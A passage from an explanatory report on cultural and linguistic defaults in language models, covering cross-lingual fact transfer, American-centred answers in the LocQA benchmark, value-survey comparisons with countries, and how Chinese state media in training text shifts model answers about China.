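Sharing is far from complete. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, measured how well facts cross between 12 languages. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of those languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German films. They wrote 384 questions from these articles, translated each into the other 11 languages, and asked models to answer from memory. For each model, they calculated two scores:

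- overall score = share of all cases in which the model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language of the question
- transfer score = share of cases answered correctly in the language of the question, counting only facts that the model gets right in the article's language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6 percent, and a transfer score of 65.0 percent. Dividing the first by the second shows that it got about 64 percent of the facts right in their original language, but it missed about a third of those when the language changed. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, had a transfer score of 23.5 percent.

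Models transferred facts more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all of its German facts to Indonesian, but only 23.5 percent of its Portuguese facts to Japanese. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 points. Larger models did better overall mostly because they recalled more facts in the original language.

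The test assumes that a fact with no Wikipedia article in a language is also rare elsewhere in that language, which isn't always true. The models tested are also from 2024 and early 2025. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 lost little British and American knowledge in the Nigerian tests described earlier, but such facts are common in English text. Those results don't show whether the models are equally good at giving English speakers facts that appear only in Hindi.

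Incomplete transfer between languages can strengthen a default. If German text about a custom never influences English answers, but English text about a similar custom influences German ones, the English version will appear in both languages. But Goldman and colleagues' results don't show that English always has this advantage. Facts from Hindi articles crossed to other languages 78.6 percent of the time on average, while facts from other languages reached Hindi 59.6 percent of the time.

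### Better transfer, fewer local answers

Developers can make a model share more knowledge across languages. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four ways to do this on Google's Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One method trains the model to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors in the middle layers, and unrelated sentences different ones. Another shifts the model's internal state towards English by adding a fixed vector while the model is running.

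The researchers used academic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, and questions about everyday life, whose answers differ by country. They removed the country's name from the everyday questions, so the language was the model's only clue to the country. Matching the vectors of translations raised accuracy on the academic questions by an average of 2.3 percentage points, the most of the four methods. But all four lowered accuracy on the everyday questions. The largest average loss, 3.4 points, came from a method that trains the model on translated versions of one answer and teaches it to prefer the version in the language of the question. This teaches the model to change an answer's language but keep its content, which may be why it answered fewer everyday questions correctly.

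These changes are small and were measured in one model of moderate size. The scoring also assumes that language reliably indicates country, so an answer to a Spanish question counted as correct only if it fitted Spain. Still, the losses on everyday questions were consistent across the methods and nearly all the languages, and the breakfast example gives a reason to expect the same trade-off.

The trade-off between the two kinds of knowledge may not be fixed. Han and colleagues found that academic questions in different languages had similar vectors from the models' middle layers onwards, while the vectors for everyday questions became similar only in later layers. In the breakfast example, a model can have a high s for chemistry and a lower s for breakfast.

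### Instructions and ratings that start in English

Instruction tuning uses far less text than the first stage of training, but it directly affects how a model answers. Han and colleagues note that developers usually create multilingual instruction data by translating English examples. For their own tests, they machine-translated about 6,000 English requests and answers into the other six languages. A request for a Thanksgiving menu still teaches the model what an American might cook for the holiday, even when the request and answer are translated into Korean.

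After this kind of tuning, Gemma chose British or American answers to non-English questions more often, which is evidence that tuning can strengthen a default. But the researchers didn't compare the translated examples with requests and answers that Koreans or Greeks had written themselves, so the English origin of the data may not be the cause. Simply training a model to give confident answers might have a similar effect.

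Ratings could work in the same direction. In one common form of training on ratings, the ideal result changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the difference between the two answers' ratings, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model describes an American wedding in half its answers and an Indian one in the other half, so the odds are 1. If raters prefer the American version because it is more familiar, and d/β is 2, the odds become e², or about 7.4, and the American wedding appears in 88 percent of the answers.

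The formula shows what could happen if raters had such a preference, but it doesn't show that they do. Raters who know India might score the Indian version higher, and a company can ask them to penalise answers that assume a country. For their index, Wan and colleagues also asked companies where the people who write training data live, and companies tended to disclose little in that area too. Of the possible causes, the direct evidence is weakest for English ratings.

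### How a majority becomes nearly every answer

A model can also exaggerate the majority in its training text at the moment of answering. A model that exactly reproduced the mix in the earlier example of 1,000 pages about Buddhism would leave ritual out of 71 percent of its short answers. Most systems, however, have a setting called temperature, which divides the scores z before the model turns them into probabilities. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, a temperature of T gives the first answer this new probability:

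p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Answers without ritual | Answers that mention ritual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0, a model would present the same view every time, whether that view had 51 percent or 99 percent support in the training text. Asking the question again wouldn't help a user find the other view.

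The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on a real chatbot is harder to estimate, because systems apply the temperature to one token at a time and not to whole views. A long answer can also describe both meditation and ritual, so the exaggeration is most likely in short answers, such as a single name or the first example given.

### Local knowledge that goes unused

A model may give an American answer because it never learned the local one, or because it learned the local one but doesn't use it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second case in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

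The researchers tested seven models on names, cities and everyday culture in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali. Each question had two possible answers, one American and one from another country. They asked each question with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and calculated a gap:

gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language without it

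The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. Detailed results for Gemma 2 9B show how much difference naming the country made.

| Country | Local answers, country not named | Local answers, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 89.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the language alone helped the model only a little. But the model had learned most of the local answers, because it gave them when told the country. A less direct clue was often enough. When the researchers put a local dish, city, currency or object in front of the question, the gap shrank sharply in every model and language.

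In the United States row, this model chose the American answer only about 60 percent of the time when the question was in English and named no country, which complicates the idea of a uniform American default. Some of the questions, such as which of two names is likely "here", have no good answer without a country. Instead of choosing the American answer, GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions when they gave no cultural context.

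Goldman and colleagues found further signs of unused knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5 percent overall without a hint, 41.4 percent when the researchers named the language in which the fact was well known, and 47.4 percent when they gave the title of the Wikipedia article. The name of a language rarely gives away part of an answer, as a title can, so the model must have had some of the facts it failed to give at first.

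### Does the English share explain the default by itself?

The share of English in the training text does not fully explain a model's default view, because models that learned from similar text can have different defaults. Models of different sizes in one family usually learn from a similar mix of languages, but Veselovsky and colleagues found a gap of 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gap also fell from 35 points to 22 between the two sizes of Gemma 2. Han and colleagues' four methods all started from the same copy of Gemma 3 but produced different losses on local questions.

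Aya-8b had the largest gap, 68 points in Bengali, even though its developers designed Aya for many languages. This suggests that a multilingual model can have a strong default view. However, the formula compares a question in English with one in Bengali, so a model that is bad at Bengali would also have a large gap. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the differences between model sizes.

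The share of English in the training text still matters. A model can't give a local answer it never learned, and the lean towards English was weaker in Apertus than in Llama 2, though the two models also differ in many ways besides their training text. Changing the share may also have uneven effects. If English text favours one answer, all other text favours another, and the model always gives the more likely one, cutting English from 90 to 60 percent of the text doesn't change the answer, but cutting it to 40 percent does.

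A direct test would take models that differ only in how much of their training data is English and compare their answers to questions about everyday life in several countries. Harrasse and colleagues trained such models, with English shares ranging from 20 to 90 percent, but studied how they process language rather than whose customs they describe.

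## How strongly models default to the United States

Mor-Lan and colleagues measured which country 32 models assume when a question doesn't name one. Their dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as how many seats the parliament has or when the constitution was signed. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for the main countries where each language is spoken. This gave 49 locales (language-country pairs) and 2,156 answers, 44 for each locale. The annotators had to avoid words that pointed to a particular country. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

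The models received each question with no instructions and answered in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each response with the known answers and recorded which of them the response gave as correct. Its judgements matched those of human annotators in 92 percent of a sample of 80.

### Subtracting coincidences

The researchers' main score is the global bias, which they calculate for the 11 languages other than English:

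global bias = observed share of responses that include the American answer − expected share

For each question, the expected share is the fraction of the language's countries for which the American answer is also correct. The formula subtracts it because a model can give the American answer without defaulting to the United States. For example, the legal drinking age is 20 in Japan, but it is 21 in the United States and in both Indonesia and Malaysia, the two countries that LocQA covers in Indonesian.

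| Language of the question | Expected share of "21" | Score if the response includes 21 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Indonesian | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

When a model answers "21" in Indonesian, it may be giving the Indonesian law or repeating the American one, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A simple count of American answers would include it along with "21" in Japanese, which is wrong for Japan.

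As the last column shows, a model's score drops when its response in Indonesian gives no age, even though that response contains no country's answer. About 18 percent of responses contained none of the known answers, so this could have affected the ranking of the models. But the ranking stayed much the same when Mor-Lan and colleagues left those responses out.

On average, 50 percent of responses included the American answer, against an expected 26 percent, for a global bias of 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about 0 and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42. Bias also varied widely by subject. On questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the phone code, 41 percent of responses included the American answer, against an expected 10 percent. On questions about law, 59 percent did, against an expected 54 percent, so there was almost no bias.

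Nine of the 44 questions are about language, such as which word is the longest in the dictionary. For most of these, the "American" answer is a fact about English that is also true in Britain and Australia. The bias of 0.23 on the language questions therefore indicates a default to English more than to the United States.

### What the American answers looked like

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses with an American element into types. Besides coincidental matches, there were four:

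| Type | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the local answer is there, with the American one added | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists Korea (+82), the United States and Canada (+1) and Japan (+81) |
| Selection: the model picks the one local option that matches the American answer | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answers 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
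| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model answers 17 September 1787 |
| Framing: the model uses the United States or English as a point of comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model describes Spanish and then English "as a comparison" |

Erasure is plainly a failure, since no French-speaking country in the dataset has a constitution from that date. Intrusion is harder to condemn because it doesn't misinform the user. Someone in Seoul who gets the Korean list can find the right code at once, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles needs the American one. Intrusion still shows which foreign country a model singles out.

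The example of selection is also ambiguous, because a model could answer 911 without any preference for the United States. Mexico also uses 911 and has more Spanish speakers than any other country, so a model that guessed the user's most likely location would give the same answer. That answer could still be dangerous for somebody in Spain, where the emergency number is 112.

The 50 percent figure therefore overstates how often people get an American fact instead of their own country's. Erasure accounts for 6.5 percent of responses. Adding every case of selection raises the total to about 15 percent, but some of those answers will have been right for the person asking.

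### Longer lists after instruction tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning to find out whether it increases the American default. They showed both versions three sample questions with short answers, such as 2 + 2, so that both would answer in the same format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher global bias. Larger models tended to have a higher bias than smaller ones, before and after tuning.

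But the score counts any response that includes the American answer, even alongside others. Tuned models gave more answers per question, and the increase in a model's number of answers correlated with the rise in its global bias at 0.95. A model that answered "20" in Japanese before tuning and "20 in Japan, 21 in the United States" afterwards would go from 0 to 1 on that question, even though its answer for Japan was the same.

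Longer lists can't explain the whole rise, though. LocQA covers 46 countries, because three appear under two languages. If a model added two random foreign countries to the Japanese answer, it would include the United States only about 4 percent of the time (2/45). For the score to rise as it did, the models must have chosen the United States far more often. The United States may be a sensible example because it has a large population and many immigrants, but a neighbouring country could often be more useful to an Indonesian or Brazilian reader.

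Tuning also had the benefit of tending to make countries within a language more equal, so that answers for the largest ones dominated less. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe tuning as turning models from "local simulators" into "global observers". That seems fair for longer lists, but their phrase "Cultural Alignment Tax" suggests that models lose local knowledge, and the rise in global bias doesn't show that they do.

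### Asking for a single answer

Allowing only one answer is one way to distinguish a real default from a long list. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, did this with 60 short prompts about taxes, pensions, workers' rights and similar matters, none of which named a country. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models in English and Chinese. An annotator who couldn't see which model had written each response recorded whose rules it described. The table combines the results from all seven models.

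| Language and instruction | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| English, one answer only | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

In English, the models mostly compared countries or kept to general principles until they were told to give one answer. Three quarters of their answers then followed American rules. In Chinese, American rules almost never appeared. All seven models, including those from American companies, gave American rules more often in English than in Chinese.

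This looks very different from LocQA, where half of all non-English responses included the American answer. Part of the difference comes from how responses were counted, since Wang and Suresh put a response that describes both Chinese and American rules under "several countries". The subject also matters, because LocQA's own legal questions showed little American bias. Models can also identify the relevant country more easily from a question in Chinese than from one in Indonesian or French, because they have learned from a great deal of Chinese text, most Chinese speakers live in one country, and the prompts used the simplified characters that are standard in mainland China.

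If a Chinese speaker who works in Germany asks about unemployment insurance, a model that doesn't default to the United States will probably describe China's rules instead of Germany's.

### When the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Here, giving the American answer instead of the Mexican one is a mistake. In more accurate models, a larger share of the errors tended to involve the American answer. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that were right more than 70 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the preference for American answers persists as models improve.

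The figures for two imaginary models show what this does and doesn't mean:

| Model | Errors in 100 questions | Errors with the American answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Stronger | 10 | 2 | 20% |

American answers make up twice as large a share of the stronger model's errors, but it gives half as many of them by mistake. The correlation suggests that better models lose their other errors faster than their American ones, so a company that wants to remove the last few mistakes can't rely on general improvement alone. The judging model had instructions to count any mention of the American answer, even one made for comparison, which may inflate the share for models that write longer responses.

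### American or Anglo-American?

Descriptions of the default view often combine Britain and the United States, as Luo and colleagues did in their 2023 trials of ChatGPT. The global bias can't test this, because it compares every answer with the American one only. But LocQA has a second score, the regional bias, which compares countries that share a language:

regional bias(country) = country's share of the matches in the model's answers / its share of the matches in the dataset

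A score above 1 means a country's answers appear more often than they would if the model treated all the countries alike. In English, the United States scored above 1, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below 1. The models' default in English therefore favors the United States over these three other English-speaking countries.

Population accounts for some of this difference. Across all the languages, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher on average. The United States has about 60 times as many English speakers as New Zealand, and log₁₀ 60 is about 1.8, so the trend predicts a gap of 1.8 × 0.19 = 0.34. But population explains less than half of the variation between countries, and Spain and France also scored high in their languages.

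Mor-Lan and colleagues don't list Britain among the countries that stand out in either direction. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American and British English more closely. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants that differ in spelling or vocabulary, and counted how often each form appeared in text that developers use for training. The American form was more common in all six large text collections and in all 21 public datasets for later training, where it made up 76 percent of the occurrences.

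The models' own writing also leaned American. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o factual questions without specifying a variety of English, their software classified 79 percent of its answers as American and the rest as British. When they requested British English, 45 percent were still classified as American. For StableLM 2, a small model from a British developer, the request lowered the figure only from 74 percent to 70. The software makes mistakes (it was right about 93 percent of the time on news articles), and an answer in American English can still give British facts, such as the British drinking age. But if the models favored neither variety, the split should have been closer to even.

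On everyday manners, the models' default resembles several English-speaking countries, not only the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which over 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviors such as flirting or reading a newspaper are in various situations. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's ratings, and then to rate the same behaviors and situations with no society named. In three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. The estimates for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain were also among the closest.

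The same ratings were much less close to Americans' actual answers. By that comparison, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The default is therefore closer to a model's estimate of American ratings than to the real ones. It is also not far from the model's estimates for other societies. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the default differed from the estimated American ratings by 0.11 to 0.20 points on average, and from the mean of all 90 estimates by 0.19 to 0.30.

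### From facts to opinions

Researchers measure a model's default on contested questions, such as whether a good democracy matters more than a strong economy, by comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from an international Pew Research Center survey and the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and morals in dozens of countries. They gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

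For each country, they compared the model's probabilities P with the shares Q of people who chose each option:

similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 when the two sets of answers are identical to 1 when they have no option in common. For each country, the researchers averaged the similarity over all the questions in its survey.

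By this measure, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, though they could still differ widely from those people's answers. When asked to choose between democracy and the economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. The last column applies the formula to that question, treating it as a choice between two options.

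| Country | People who chose a strong economy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

Americans' responses match the model's most closely, yet four in ten Americans chose an option that the model would almost never choose. A user who took the model's answer for the American view would be badly mistaken.

The study covered one model from 2023, whose training text was mostly English and whose raters were mainly North American. The result also held for other models of that period. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), five models, all tested in English, gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

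### Claude and the World Values Survey

A more recent study, *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), suggests that the default on moral and political questions is not especially American. The constitution is the list of written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them most. Claude's answers correlated best with the average answers of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. With only 52 usable questions, the margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap, so the exact order means little.

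Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude answered 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. For the death penalty, it answered 1, while the lowest national average was 1.67.

Comparing a single respondent with national averages exaggerates how unusual Claude is. An average can reach 10 only if everybody in the country answers 10. Many Danes and Icelanders personally answer 10, and each of them is also "outside the range of all countries". Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may inflate the result. On some questions, though, the gap is too wide for this to matter much. On a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as incentives), Claude answered 2, and the lowest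 national average was 4.37.

It would be fairer to say that Claude gives the same strongly liberal answer almost every time, whereas people in any country would give a mixture. It answered 40 of the 47 questions identically in all five attempts, even at the model's maximum temperature. The exaggeration of a majority view described earlier would have this effect, but so would training on principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

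### Does another language bring back national differences?

Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers did not move towards the opinions of Russians, Chinese or Turks. When asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest, the model defended free speech, although 57 percent of people in Turkey thought the government should be able to prevent such calls. Naming the country changed the answers more, but could exaggerate opinions there. About 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave that answer a probability of 74 percent, up from under 1 percent.

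Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages. They took 13 questions about whether acts such as divorce, tax fraud or political violence can be justified, and put them to GPT-4o-mini in the original wording of each country's survey. To compare countries, they calculated a distance between the scores, first for people and then for the model:

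distance = √(mean of the squared differences between the two countries' scores)

Suppose one country scores divorce at 8 and abortion at 6, and another scores both at 4. The distance between them is √((16 + 4) / 2), or about 3.2. If the model gives 6 and 5 in the first country's language and 5 and 4 in the second's, the distance between its answers is only 1. Similarly, the model's answers changed with the language but made Western countries and the rest of the world look more alike than they are.

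The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery and fare-dodging in almost every language, so national differences nearly disappeared. Its answers on abortion, divorce and similar questions varied much less than people's do. Its answers on political violence varied more than people's do, although people nearly everywhere reject it. Changing the language of a question can therefore hide real differences between speakers or create false ones.

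The method could not distinguish between some countries. The surveys in Chile and Colombia were both entirely in Spanish, so the model's scores for the two are necessarily identical. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar problem with four newer models, even though they named the society in the question. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

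Those newer models generally estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size when the questions were in English. When the researchers asked in the local language for 16 societies, that shortfall shrank by 22 to 69 percent, depending on the model. But the extra variation did not always match the real differences. In a further test with four societies and four languages, it brought two models closer to the real differences and did not help the other two.

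Other recent tests support this. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese and found no significant difference on most of the value dimensions it measured. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that asking a question in the user's native language moved Claude towards putting the group first, but moved Gemini towards putting the individual first. If the language gave models access to its speakers' values, both models should have moved in the same direction.

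Studies disagree more about what happens when users say where they live. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that naming the country had a large effect on all three models. Pourdavood added "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries to requests for advice, and found that the position behind Claude's advice hardly changed, and in three quarters of the cases did not change at all. The first study measured a general leaning towards the group or the individual, while the second measured positions on divisive matters such as abortion and military rule. A model might well adjust how much weight it gives to a user's family without changing the position it takes on abortion, but nobody has compared the two kinds of question in one experiment.

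### What survey questions miss

Survey questions force models to make choices that users may never ask them to make. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of how this affects the results and finds that they disagree even on the direction of the effect. In some studies, models express their values more strongly when they can answer freely. In others, forced answers become closer to random once the researchers correct for the order of the options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) presents the same question about the importance of religion with the options in ascending and descending order, because reversing them can change a model's answer even though it wouldn't matter to a careful reader.

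Refusals leave gaps in the data on the most important questions. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a Llama model declined to answer the two most value-laden questions in the set. In Pourdavood's survey, Claude refused 15 percent of the time when instructed to choose the option that best represented its view, and 44 percent of the time without that instruction. Claude gave nearly the same answers to the questions it answered under both conditions, so the instruction probably didn't create the views. But the survey gives little idea of how Claude would treat some subjects, such as belief in God, in a conversation.

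National averages obscure the views of people who disagree with the majority in their own country. They are also a poor target for a chatbot. Durmus and colleagues recognise this and decline to say what the right level of representation would be.

The most serious gap is that a multiple-choice answer can't show whether a model states its view as the truth, because the format leaves no room to attribute the view or mention another. Pourdavood's study helps because it also turned each survey question into a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just told him he is gay. Another copy of Claude classified the 715 responses, and a human who checked 40 of them agreed on all but one. About 61 percent presented several perspectives but leaned towards one, 30 percent recommended a single position, and 5 percent gave the perspectives equal weight. Only 3.5 percent left the matter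 to the user's own values or culture.

These differences were hard to predict from the survey scores. Claude chose the end of the scale both on whether men make better leaders and on whether sex before marriage is justifiable. But 80 percent of its advice on gender and family recommended a single position, compared with 13 percent of its advice on moral questions such as abortion, divorce and euthanasia. Users may therefore hear about other views on only one of two topics where Claude's survey answers were identical.

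## Political answers and the influence of national media

Asking a political question in the local language can avoid a model's American or Western default only if the model draws on text in that language and the text reflects what its speakers think. Text from countries where the government controls the press often doesn't. Suppose half the people in a country support its leader and half don't, and all of them write equally often, but censors remove nine out of ten critical texts. For every 50 supportive texts, 5 critical ones remain, so criticism makes up about 9 percent (5/55) of what a model could learn from. A model that reproduced this mix exactly would greatly understate opposition to the leader.

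State media can make up a large part of the web text in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from news outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence, and measured how much of the web data used to train language models comes from such outlets. The share reached 17.8 percent in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in China. Uyghur web text is therefore a poor guide to what Uyghurs think, though the figure doesn't show which governments' outlets supplied the text.

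### Official wording in Chinese training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, reports six connected studies. The first five trace the influence of Chinese state media on commercial models' answers, and the sixth compares 37 countries.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They searched it for documents that shared many five-word sequences with state-scripted news articles or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent. These were about 41 times as common in the dataset as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, which the researchers describe as a more independent source on Chinese politics (*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Good Authority).

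The overall share is small, but most web pages aren't about politics. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From*, only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of the official wording. A match doesn't prove that a page is propaganda, because a page that quotes an official statement to criticise it would also match.

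Companies keep the training text of their commercial models secret, so the second study tested what those models remember. The researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the expected second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text. The companion page *Memorization Evidence* explains how the researchers scored the completions:

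distance = (characters to insert, delete or replace) / (length of the expected ending)

An ending counted as memorised if its distance from the original was below 0.4, so a ten-character ending could have three characters wrong. The result is good evidence that the models were trained on the material. It is only weak evidence that the material influenced their answers, because a model can complete a slogan without endorsing it.

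### Adding state media to a model's training

In the third study, the researchers controlled the training text. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. They trained separate copies further on scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese text from CulturaX, and compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, each copy would give the more favourable answer half the time.

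The copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted documents gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. Other state news had a smaller effect, and general Chinese text had the smallest, though it still moved answers in the government's favour. The content of the extra text therefore mattered, not only its language. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted documents called China "a democratic country".

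Because the researchers chose the training documents for each copy, this experiment shows cause and effect, but not how strong the effect is in a commercial model. Waight and colleagues point out in Good Authority that recent training documents influence a model more, and these were the last ones used. A company would mix the same documents into trillions of other tokens and then tune the model on instructions and ratings. Llama 2's original training text also contained very little Chinese to offset the new material.

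Training on Chinese documents changed answers in other languages too, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. The largest effects were in languages with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. The effect was stronger for questions in Chinese than in English, so the researchers had a prediction to test on commercial models. If those models had learned from state media, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

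### The same questions in Chinese and English

Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which had come from a Chinese question. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, their ratings were no different from chance, so a generally more positive tone in Chinese is unlikely to explain the result.

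The researchers then used language models as judges so they could test more answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. In the fifth study, they replaced their own questions with ones that real users had asked, and found the same pattern. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much.

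All of those models are now obsolete, so Waight and colleagues repeated the work with models from 2026. For *Model Audit*, they asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 828 questions about six countries. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, had up to six models judge each pair, and averaged the verdicts. Every model again gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

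The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59 percent, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. It described China's political system in English as "whole-process people's democracy". In *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore compared different models' answers in the same language, using a formula for ranking players in a tournament:

P(A is more favourable than B) = a / (a + b)

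Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, estimated from all the comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so it would be judged more favourable than an average model in 40 / 41, or 98 percent, of comparisons. A company could therefore close the gap between languages by making its model repeat the government's position in all of them. One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model, which might apply a different standard for what counts as favourable.

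The original percentages and the new ones aren't strictly comparable. In the original study, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost to a real answer in the other language. The rerun left out every question that a model refused in either language, which was 22.5 percent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most sensitive questions may well be overrepresented among those left out.

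### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, the researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. This excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, whose speakers live under many governments. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the difference between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more often the favourable one. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and in some the local-language answer was slightly less favourable. The rerun described in *Cross-National Audit* produced the same pattern.

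This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people publish and how they customarily write about leaders. The gap between local-language and English answers could also come partly from unusually negative English text, since English-language media criticise the government of Turkmenistan more than that of Denmark. In that case, a large gap would not by itself show that the local answer is less accurate.

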